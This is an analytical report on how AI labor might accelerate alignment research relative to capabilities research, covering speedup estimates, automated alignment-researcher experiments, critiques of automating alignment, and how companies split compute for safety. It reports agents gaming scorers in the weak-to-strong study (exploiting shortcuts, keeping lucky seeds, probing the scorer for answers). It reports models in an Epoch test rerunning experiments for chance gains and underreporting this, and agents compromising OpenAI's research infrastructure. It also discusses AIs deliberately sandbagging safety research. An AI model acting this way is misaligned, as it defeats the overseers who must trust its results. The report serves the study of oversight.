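- In informal polls at Anthropic in October, staff put their own speedup at about 12-fold on average. METR gives this little weight, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.
- Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this implies a speedup of more than two for researchers, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.
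- Anthropic reports that AI did 26% of its research and development work in August with only high-level supervision. By the formula in METR's simple timelines model, automating 26% of the work adds only 35% to labor, so most of a fourfold speedup would have to come from AI helping people with the rest.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment that doesn't rely on people's impressions. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup. The experiment covers only one task and doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

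### The case for crediting compute

In a LessWrong post on November 28, 2026, Tadepalli objected that research compute deserves more of the credit. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but not in the compute used for experiments. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, Tadepalli argues, Anthropic has a strong reason to give them K times as much compute to test their ideas. Progress then rises by a factor of K^0.55 from labor and K^0.45 from compute. Labor therefore gets 55% of the credit, which reduces METR's 80% to 44%.

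Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code. With AI, the researcher said, they try far more of them. Running more experiments usually requires more chips.

The weak point is the assumption that Anthropic could get those chips. Chips are scarce, so extra research compute probably has to come from training or from customers, and the company gives up more valuable uses as it takes more. Figures from You show that Anthropic's total compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, but not how much of it went to experiments or whether spending on experiments grew unusually fast in the past year. Without that information, 44% is only what Greenblatt's equation implies for a company that scales both inputs together.

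If Anthropic bought extra experiment compute only because AI researchers could use it, METR could reasonably credit AI with the whole gain. A forecaster still needs to separate the contribution of the compute from that of the AI researchers, because the next doubling would then need more chips as well as better AI.

Tadepalli's argument also lowers the estimate of how much labor Cotra's two- to threefold increase in software progress would take. If experiment compute grows in step with labor, the increase takes two to three times the labor instead of four to nine. At a parallel-work exponent of 0.5, speeding everyone up four- to ninefold is equivalent to having 16 to 81 times as many people, and a two- to threefold speedup is equivalent to having 4 to 9 times as many. Even 81 times as many people is probably far fewer than the millions of nominal researcher-equivalents that Anthropic's chips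 could supply.

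## Does the conversion hold for alignment research?

An hour of AI labor seems to be worth about as much in alignment as in capabilities research when a score shows whether the work succeeded. When people have to judge the results, it is probably worth less in alignment, where researchers often can't safely test whether a conclusion is right. In one Anthropic experiment, AI agents costing $22 an hour did far better than two human researchers on an alignment problem with a clear measure of success. Agents have mostly failed on open-ended research questions, both in alignment and in other fields.

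### Ordinary code and small experiments

Alignment researchers spend much of their time on the same kinds of coding and experiments as capabilities researchers, so AI labor should be about as useful to them for that work.

Alignment could even get more out of each AI researcher than capabilities research does, because many of its experiments are small. Testing whether a more efficient way to train frontier models works at scale may take a large run, but a study of why models flatter their users can often start with a model that fits on one chip. If alignment experiments need so little compute, a compute shortage holds the research back less, and more of the extra labor turns into progress.

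This advantage might not last. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, points out that if dangerous behavior arises in pre-training, researchers will have to try different kinds of pre-training, which could quickly become expensive.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

The best-documented test of AI labor on an alignment problem dates from April 2026, when Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave a team of agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. To study this now, researchers substitute a weak model for the human supervisor and use its often mistaken judgments to train a stronger model. They want the student to end up much better than its teacher, and they measure success as:

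> performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the student's score when it trains on correct answers. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right and a student trained on correct answers gets 80%. A student that learns from the teacher and gets 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points, or 0.75 of the gap.

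The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, so each training run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task. Each had its own isolated workspace, but they shared a forum for findings and a store of code. A separate server scored their predictions without showing them the correct answers. The agents chose their own ideas and experiments. They reached 0.97 within five days, after a total of 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000 for model use and training runs.

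Many of their ideas were simple. One method trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. It scored 0.68.

The agents needed help to avoid duplicating one another's work, so each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that without these suggestions the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score. Nine copies of one model therefore accomplish less than nine independent researchers unless someone assigns them different approaches, which is a reason to expect a parallel-work exponent below 1.

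The comparison is uneven because the human researchers had far fewer hours and tuned existing methods instead of inventing new ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so part of their 0.97 score may come from fitting the test questions.

### Cheating and transfer

The agents also raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. On a math version of the task, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right and had the student pick it. On a coding version, where the student was supposed to judge whether a program was correct, agents ran the program against tests instead. Some agents repeated training with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Some worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed.

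Wen and colleagues predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found others after the team patched the environment. Limits on submissions stopped the cheating only when they were very strict, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Anthropic reports that the team caught and disqualified the entries produced by cheating, but the team had to look for them.

The honest methods transferred unevenly. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, where it about doubled the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on math but made the student model worse on coding. When the team tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. The team suspects its simple setup was the cause and doesn't regard the failure as fundamental.

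The method that scored 0.97 may not have been tested in production. Anthropic's summary describes the method used on Sonnet 4 as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical post, that method had scored 0.78.

### Ten more alignment failures

In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner found better transfer. They set agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and a tendency to give in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each problem, five agents spent up to 48 hours devising ways to train the behavior out of a small model. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one chip.

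Several benchmarks contributed to each score, so an agent couldn't score well by fitting just one. A separate evaluator rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and an AI monitor read the code before every run. On all ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large, though none was a commercial model like Sonnet 4.

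For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the problems, and had up to eight hours to develop them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods per problem. The best of 150 noisy scores also tends to overstate how good the method is.

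More surprisingly, the agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea, so people may not need to supply the research direction on problems with good benchmarks. This result fits Anthropic's suggestion after the first study that volume might make up for a lack of research taste.

### The price of an agent-hour

In the weak-to-strong experiment, each AI agent working on one well-scored alignment problem cost $22 an hour, or about $180 for an eight-hour day. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, or $1,200 a day.

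The agents recovered four times as much of the gap as the two researchers who set the baseline, probably at about the same cost. If the researchers each worked eight hours a day for all seven days, their 112 hours would cost $16,800 at $150 an hour.

The agents did at least as much in 800 hours as the people did in 112, so matching an hour of human work took at most about seven agent-hours. The true figure must be lower, because the agents reached 0.97 and the people only 0.23. We can't calculate it, because no one knows how long people would have needed to reach 0.97, or whether they would have reached it at all.

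The price of $22 per agent-hour can also be converted into chips. At the 2024 rental price of $2 an hour, an H100 costs $48 a day, which pays for 2.2 agent-hours, or about 0.3 eight-hour workdays. Epoch AI's median for GPT-5 is about 15 workers per H100-equivalent. The gap is this large partly because the $22 includes experiments and the profit margin on model use. In the follow-up, inference alone cost about $4 per agent-hour, which gives 1.5 agent-workdays per H100-equivalent.

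If inference cost about $4 an hour in the first study too, experiments made up around 80% of the total cost. METR found a similar share on the NanoGPT speedrun. So even when alignment experiments are small, a company that budgets only for tokens will overestimate how much research it can afford.

### Questions without a ready-made score

Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision because it was "unusually well-suited to automation", with a single measure of success. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that had no such measure in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results as conference reviewers would.

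One of the questions, which is close to alignment research, was how the personas a language model can adopt are structured and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the inputs to a model for tabular data differ from its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate allowance for experiments.

The agents reviewed the literature and did all the engineering, including fixing broken machines and running hundreds of experiments. The researchers still rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the researchers' own, but dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats but kept the flawed design.

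Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent, so a bigger budget would probably have made little difference. The formula for researcher-equivalents assumes that more tokens mean more research, and here that assumption stopped holding at around $1,000 of model use.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But the reviews weren't borderline, and repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced nearly all the same failures.

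A capabilities problem gave a similar result, even though it had a clear score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to invent a new training technique. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments. Epoch AI compared their techniques with a recent human method, unknown to the models, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

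Both models overstated what they had done. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance, and their records include acknowledgments that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol did not mention them. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method did better, but still did not match that method's performance.

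AI labor is therefore worth much less on open-ended problems in both fields. Alignment is at a disadvantage only if a larger share of its work is open-ended, which none of these studies measured. If the shares do differ, the effect could be large. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks in capabilities research but only 50% in alignment, and each field has 1,000 people and a million AI researcher-equivalents. By Tadepalli's formula, capabilities research would have about 36 times the capacity of alignment research.

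### Carlsmith's argument

In an April 2025 essay, Carlsmith argued that people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely and should try very hard to do it. Making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of work. If AI is speeding up capabilities research at the same time, human researchers alone will probably be too slow.

Carlsmith's goal is an AI that can do every part of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and is probably much easier. It could then help with the remaining problems.

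The main obstacle in the essay is evaluation. Developers can train an AI to do good research, or trust the research it produces, only if they can tell good work from bad. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of work by how people check it:

- Some work has a number to improve, such as a benchmark score.
- Ordinary science has no single number, but researchers can test an interpretation with further experiments, and their record of eventually agreeing on the answer is good.
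- Conceptual research offers no such test, so people can only think and argue about it. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy and futurism, where experts go on disagreeing for a very long time.

A lot of alignment research is ordinary science in this sense, and Carlsmith expects it to be about as hard to automate as biology or physics. Companies will want to automate those fields anyway, so they have a commercial reason to solve the evaluation problem. Other alignment research is conceptual, such as working out which dangers to expect or combining many kinds of evidence to judge whether a system is safe.

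Carlsmith's plan is to automate the experimental part first. AIs could then run huge numbers of experiments on ways of checking AI work, such as having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge or studying what happens inside a model. People could use the best methods to check conceptual research. The plan depends on people doing most of the conceptual work needed to reach that first stage, and Carlsmith is only cautiously optimistic that they can.

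Anthropic had a similar hope for its experiment. A weak-to-strong method that worked in every field could help train AI researchers on tasks that people find hard to judge.

### Replies to Carlsmith

In the discussion of the essay, one reader argued that capabilities research may be easier to automate because developers can ultimately judge it by something objective, such as revenue, and can recover from mistakes. Alignment research depends on human judgment, the reader said, and a bad enough mistake could be permanent. Carlsmith mostly agreed and took this as a reason to slow capabilities research.

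Another reader doubted that ordinary science is as separate from conceptual work as the essay suggests. The reader had found two figures, about 1 and 10 milliseconds, for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both numbers. Somebody had to realize that one experiment had probably measured something different, which was how quickly the chemical left the gap between the cells.

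Carlsmith answered that an AI could suggest such an explanation and people could then test it. The reader replied that people can check a flaw the AI points out, but when it reports none, they can't easily check whether it missed one. I find this the hardest point to answer, because a safety assessment is largely a claim that nothing important is missing.

A third objection was to Carlsmith's hope that commercial pressure will solve evaluation. An investor can give an AI money and check a year later whether it has made a legal profit, without having to judge its reasoning. Much of the economy could work this way, so companies might automate it without learning how to evaluate research.

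The fullest reply came from the UK AI Security Institute in May 2026. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a program in which each generation of AI researchers helps produce the evidence that the next generation is safe. They argue that the program could end in a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if none of the AIs is trying to deceive anyone. A misaligned AI could make this worse by doing the research badly on purpose.

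Their argument starts from tasks where people make systematic errors of judgment. Researchers can't test whether a powerful AI is safe by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge what the results imply for the real system. If they train an AI on their own flawed judgments, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones they don't notice. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would, which reviewers won't know to look for.

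Researchers can also make errors when they combine individually sound results. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and that each of ten papers, on its own, doubles the odds that it is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1. If all ten rest on one shared assumption and together provide only as much evidence as one paper, the odds rise to 2 to 1, leaving a one-in-three chance that the AI is unsafe.

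Copies of one model share their training, so they probably share many blind spots. This matters less in capabilities research, where a thousand attempts are worthwhile if one succeeds, because a benchmark will usually show which one it was. A safety assessment has to combine evidence from many results, and a thousand papers by the same model may provide much less evidence than a thousand independent papers.

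Chen and colleagues consider their own problems fairly safe from this criticism because they use a benchmark rather than human judgment to determine whether a fix works. That seems right, but someone still has to judge how much they can infer about a model in use from a better score on a deception benchmark. Progress in alignment as a whole is also hard to measure. Cotra notes that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration in terms of capabilities progress, whereas Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

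### How much AI work can people check?

For now, people who use AI research have to check it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models average 65% on Epoch AI's own regular work, judged by the standard for its staff, so someone has to find where the work falls short. *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a review of 135 AI-written papers that found integrity defects in 114. The case shows that checking only the finished manuscript is not enough, and that a careful reviewer also has to go through code and logs. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, expert grading took days per paper, which is one reason they tested only two.

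If no result counts until a person has checked it, checking sets a ceiling on useful AI labor:

> usable AI labor = full-time checkers × share of projects that pass × (AI researcher-days per project ÷ human days to check one)

The alignment agenda introduced at the start needs 10,000 researcher-years and has 200 people plus 4,320 researcher-equivalents of AI labor. Suppose each AI project takes 20 researcher-days, so the AIs finish 216 projects a day. Suppose also that the staff spend half their time checking these projects, which is equivalent to 100 full-time checkers. If each check takes two days, they can check 50 projects a day, and the other 166 pile up unchecked. The usable AI labor is then 1,000 researcher-equivalents, less than a quarter of the AI labor available.

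| Human time to check one project | Projects that pass | Usable AI researcher-equivalents | Years to finish the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed | All | 4,320 | 2.2 |
| Half a day | All | 4,000 | 2.4 |
| Half a day | One in four | 1,000 | 9 |
| Two days | All | 1,000 | 9 |
| Two days | One in four | 250 | 29 |

More chips would achieve almost nothing in the last four rows. In the fourth row, a person who switches from research to checking gives up one researcher's work but makes ten researcher-equivalents usable. If all 200 people only checked, the agenda would take five years instead of nine.

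By the same arithmetic, the largest headcounts look unusable for this kind of work. If 10,000 people spent half of each day checking the work of Epoch AI's 7 million researcher-equivalents, each person would have about 20 seconds for each researcher-day of AI work.

Good benchmarks let each hour of human checking cover more agent work, because people can use the scores to rule out most methods. In the study by Chen and colleagues, five agents working for 48 hours produced about 150 methods for one problem, far more than people could have rerun. If a person spends an eight-hour day inspecting only the highest-scoring method, each hour of checking covers 30 agent-hours. The agents also had to write a short paper on each method before seeing its results, so that readers could follow what had been tried and the agents couldn't invent a justification afterwards.

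AI reviewers might do the sorting where there is no benchmark. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, they raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts but mixed the fatal ones in with minor complaints. Neither of the two papers they reviewed was good, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. The study therefore can't show whether AI reviewers would let people skip any of the checking.

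## How do AI companies divide compute between safety and capabilities?

Outsiders know very little about the split. Anthropic appears to be the only leading AI company that has published a safety share of its research compute, about 6% in one week of July 2026. Applying that share to estimates of OpenAI's nominal AI workforce suggests that OpenAI could supply the labor of 60,000 safety researchers, roughly a hundred times the number of people who do technical safety research. This calculation depends on several guesses, including how much of its AI workforce a company would use for its own research.

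### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 17, 2026) covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic says it tracks compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

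Between July 13 and July 20, safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, Anthropic considers this a conservative estimate. The estimate doesn't count work that improves both safety and capabilities as safety work, and it leaves out the compute that runs safety classifiers, the models that screen for dangerous uses. Anthropic adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the 6% doesn't directly measure its total effort on safety.

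Leaving out the classifiers could make the safety share much smaller. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a standard format for compute reports and illustrates it with an invented company that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research, 4% on other research and 4% on safeguard classifiers, with most of the rest serving customers. Other research is 5.9% of this company's research compute, close to Anthropic's figure. Counting the classifiers as safety research too would raise the share to 11%.

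A single week may also be unrepresentative. Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute and gives 6 to safety. If it then adds 50 units for a large training run, the safety share of its research compute falls from 6% to 4%, even though the safety teams still have 6 units.

Josh You estimates that Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute in that quarter. If half of it went to research and development, as at OpenAI in 2025, then safety research's 6% share of research and development compute was worth about $1.2 billion a year. That is nearly three times what Anthropic spent on all compute in 2023.

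### What other companies disclose

OpenAI published measurements eleven days before Anthropic did. They cover how much its researchers use agents, how often the agents succeed, and how OpenAI reallocated compute when it ran into safety problems, but they don't include a safety share.

On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. Until August 6, most of the compute in its reinforcement learning experiments with Astra, its newest class of models, went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. Those runs could reasonably count as safety compute, because of their purpose, or as capabilities compute, because OpenAI needed the fixes to resume training.

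OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments on August 7, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips assigned to Astra in the workloads OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2%, while the chips assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of that drop. These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the compute in those workloads, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concludes that compute will naturally flow to other uses when a company restricts one use. Restricting the riskiest model therefore won't raise the share of compute that goes to safety unless the company also decides to give the freed chips to safety research.

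Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a safety framework that covers the automation of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, the thresholds in all three concern how much a model can speed up research, not how the company divides its compute. Chan and colleagues also note that many leading companies stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of that figure, and California law requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. As Chan and colleagues describe them, neither requirement covers the share of compute that goes to safety.

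### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI. It announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the main technical problems within four years.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. That month Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Team members hadn't known whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or a small amount at first and most of it at the end.

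The promise covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so even if the company had kept it, the promised compute would have quickly become a smaller share of the total. OpenAI's computing power grew about sixteenfold over 2024 and 2025. If the team had received a fifth of that computing power at the start of 2024 and nothing after that, it would have had about 1.25% of the company's total two years later.

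OpenAI's 20% isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 6% either. OpenAI promised a share of all its compute, including what it uses to serve customers, while Anthropic's 6% is a share of its research and development compute. If Anthropic uses half its compute for research and development, safety research gets about 3% of the total.

### From compute to AI labor

The safety share of a company's compute can be very different from the safety share of its AI labor, because much of the compute goes to training runs and experiments.

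Another invented company has 100 units of research compute. It uses 50 to train its next model, 40 for experiments and 10 to run AI researchers. Safety teams get 6 of the 100 units. Under Anthropic's rule, the training run counts as capabilities work, even if some of it makes the model safer. If experiments take 80% of the safety teams' compute, roughly as in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, the other 1.2 units run AI researchers. Safety then has 12% of the company's AI labor, twice its share of the compute. If the safety teams need larger experiments and have only 0.3 units left for AI researchers, they have 3% of the labor.

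A safety team that uses a small model gets more tokens from a unit of compute than a capabilities team that uses the company's best model, though each token may be less useful.

Anthropic also published a figure of about 12% that may be relevant, but news reports disagree about what it measures. IT之家 reports that safety's share of compute rises from 6% to 12% when Anthropic counts only AI-based research and development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead reports that 12% is the share of all research and development compute that went to AI-driven work.

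If IT之家 is right, safety's share of AI-driven research is about twice its share of all research compute, which would fit Anthropic's caveat about frontier training. If EconoTimes is right, the 12% measures how much compute Anthropic gives its AI researchers, not how many of them work on safety. EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic discussed limiting research agents' share of compute, which would require measuring that share. This slightly favors EconoTimes's reading, but IT之家's account is more detailed, and neither is conclusive. Neither report makes clear whether the compute for AI-driven work includes the experiments that agents launch.

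Anthropic's best-known figure is that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from below 1% in February. This doesn't help much here because it measures a share of work rather than compute. It also covers all of Anthropic's AI research and development, so AI could be leading much more or much less of the safety work. To produce the figure, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work logs, internal messages and other documents, then sorted them into a tree with 378 narrow categories at the lowest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

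### A worked example: 60,000 safety researchers

The example below starts from the central estimate of 20 million nominal researcher-equivalents for OpenAI's inference compute (the range is 2 million to 200 million). It assumes that OpenAI uses 5% of that labor for its own research, close to the 6% of compute that OpenBrain gives its AI researchers in *AI 2027*. It then applies Anthropic's 6% to the research labor, assuming that labor is divided the same way as compute. The last column uses 12% instead, in case IT之家's reading is correct.

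| Nominal researcher-equivalents | Used for internal research (5%) | For safety, at 6% | For safety, at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 100,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| 20 million | 1 million | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| 200 million | 10 million | 600,000 | 1.2 million |

For comparison, Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people were working full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, twice as many as in 2022. Some of them don't work on alignment. The central estimate of 60,000 is 100 times that number, and the lowest figure in the table is 10 times that number.

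Nobody is using AI labor on this scale yet. Even with 10,000 members, OpenAI's research organization would get only about 31,000 agent-workdays a day at its August rate, and 6% of that is about 1,900. The 5% assumption therefore applies to a company that has found much more work for its agents.

The time people need to check AI work would also limit the benefit. Suppose each AI project contained 20 researcher-days of work and took a person two days to check. If all 600 people spent half their time checking, they could keep up with only 3,000 researcher-equivalents, even if every project passed. Supplying 600,000 researcher-equivalents instead of 6,000 would then add little.

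The example covers only one company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Universities, governments and nonprofits could rent some of the rest for safety research, so the leading companies' safety shares don't determine the total supply of safety labor. But outside researchers would have to pay market prices and usually couldn't study a company's unreleased models.

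### How companies could report the split

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and rate how sensitive each would be for a company to share. Several of the metrics could show whether safety research is keeping up with capabilities research.

| Metric | What it could show about safety research | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Whether AI is improving faster at capabilities research | Low |
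| Experiments comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Whether AI alone can match people at each kind of research | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys on productivity | Whether AI speeds up safety teams as much as other teams | Low |
| Number of researchers on each team | How many people work on safety | Moderate to high |
| Compute used for each activity | Nothing directly, because safety isn't one of the activities | High |

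The last of these comes closest to measuring AI labor, because it separates internal inference from experiments and training. Chan and colleagues designed it to detect automation, which would probably shift compute toward internal inference. They expect compute data to be fairly easy to collect, since companies already track it closely for planning and cost control. To show what share of compute goes to safety, a company would also have to label each job as safety or capabilities.

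They recommend that companies start with the task scores and staff surveys to compare progress in safety and capabilities research. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting of compute and perhaps publish only industry totals. Publishing only totals would protect trade secrets, but nobody outside government could tell which company had cut its safety research.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland mainly wants the reports so that companies can prove they are limiting capabilities research. The auditors would have to confirm that a company uses the chips they can see as it claims, and that it has no other chips.

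Dean and Larsen explain how such a report could work. The company would log every job on its chips and who or what started it, so auditors could trace an experiment to the agent that launched it. AI systems and people would then classify the jobs. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals and describe perhaps 30 projects that aren't capabilities research, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they used. Dean and Larsen also divide internal inference into safety and capabilities, which would give a much closer measure of safety's share of AI labor than Anthropic's 6% does.

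Companies and auditors would still have to agree on what counts as safety. Dean and Larsen would classify any compute that improves capabilities as capabilities compute, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to classify too much as capabilities rather than too little, because a company facing a limit on capabilities research would have a reason to relabel it as safety. They consider classifying everything an AI company does as capabilities work, which would be the hardest rule to evade, but they want companies to be free to spend their remaining compute on safety.

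Counting research that advances both safety and capabilities entirely as capabilities work makes sense for limiting capabilities research, but it measures safety research poorly. A method that stops coding agents from cheating would not count as safety work if it also made the agents more useful. Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. Much conceptual alignment research uses hardly any compute, so a company could abandon it without visibly changing its report.

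Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations to monitor its measurements, with access similar to its own risk assessment teams'. METR's agreement with Anthropic is a possible model for handling secrets. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material. An auditor with similar rights could confirm the share of compute used for safety without revealing the projects.

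However, the auditor's measurements might not be precise enough. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would be too easy to cheat if companies were under pressure to slow down. They believe stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, it is more than the 4% that their hypothetical company spends on research outside capabilities. An audit that accurate could show whether a company had cut capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 20%, but it could easily miss a doubling of safety research.

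## How would the safety share set the pace of alignment progress?

A larger safety share speeds up alignment research, but by much less than it increases the labor. In one invented example, giving safety four times as many AI researchers shortens a three-year agenda by six months. The timing of the work and the speed of capabilities research may matter more than the size of the share. In an economic model from November 2026, a year of safety research before any further capabilities work could help cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, though both figures rest on forecasters' guesses.

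### A 10,000 researcher-year agenda

If 1,000 people worked on the alignment agenda introduced at the start, which needs 10,000 researcher-years, they would finish in ten years. A 6% safety share of the million AI researcher-equivalents that OpenAI might use for its own research would add 60,000 to the effort.

If labor simply adds up, the 61,000 researchers finish in two months. But AI copies often duplicate one another's work. With a parallel-work exponent of 0.5, 61 times the labor makes progress only 7.8 times as fast, and the agenda takes 1.3 years. Some steps may also take a fixed time, such as training a model or watching how it behaves over months of use. If a fifth of the work is like this, two of the original ten years remain however many researchers there are:

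> time = 2 + 8 ÷ 61^0.5 = 3.0 years

The table shows the same calculation with different shares of the company's million AI researchers working on safety. It leaves out the time people need to check the results.

| Safety share of AI labor | AI researchers on safety | Labor simply adds up | Exponent of 0.5 | Exponent of 0.5, and a fifth of the work can't be sped up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
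| 6% | 60,000 | 2 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 12% | 120,000 | 1 month | 0.9 years | 2.7 years |
| 25% | 250,000 | 2 weeks | 0.6 years | 2.5 years |
| 100% | 1 million | 4 days | 0.3 years | 2.3 years |

In the last column, the first 60,000 AI researchers save seven years, but the next 190,000 save only six months. The company would do better to look for ways to reduce the waiting time than to add more safety researchers. If it could halve this fixed time to one year, the agenda would take about two years at a 6% share, less than if all million AI researchers worked on safety and the wait stayed the same.

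Whether 2.5 or three years is fast enough depends on the pace of capabilities research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, uses an example in which AI goes from automating all coding to beating top experts at virtually all mental work in 18 months. On that schedule, the agenda would finish too late at any safety share in the last column.

### Does cheaper AI labor help safety catch up?

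When AI labor gets cheaper, capabilities teams get more of it too. If both fields speed up equally, cheaper labor leaves safety no further ahead or behind, and only the safety share affects the balance. Let N be the company's total AI labor, s the safety share of it, and p and q the parallel-work exponents for safety and capabilities. Apart from a constant factor:

> safety pace ÷ capabilities pace = s^p ÷ (1 − s)^q × N^(p − q)

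If the exponents are equal, N cancels out, which the argument depends on. With both at 0.5, raising the safety share from 6% to 25% multiplies the ratio by 2.3, whether the company has a thousand AI researchers or a billion.

The argument fails if the exponents differ. If the exponent is 0.4 for safety and 0.5 for capabilities, ten times the labor lowers the ratio by about 21%. If safety's exponent is 0.6 instead, the ratio rises by about 26%. Nobody has measured the two exponents separately. Many alignment experiments are small, which would raise safety's exponent, but copies of one model share blind spots, which would lower it.

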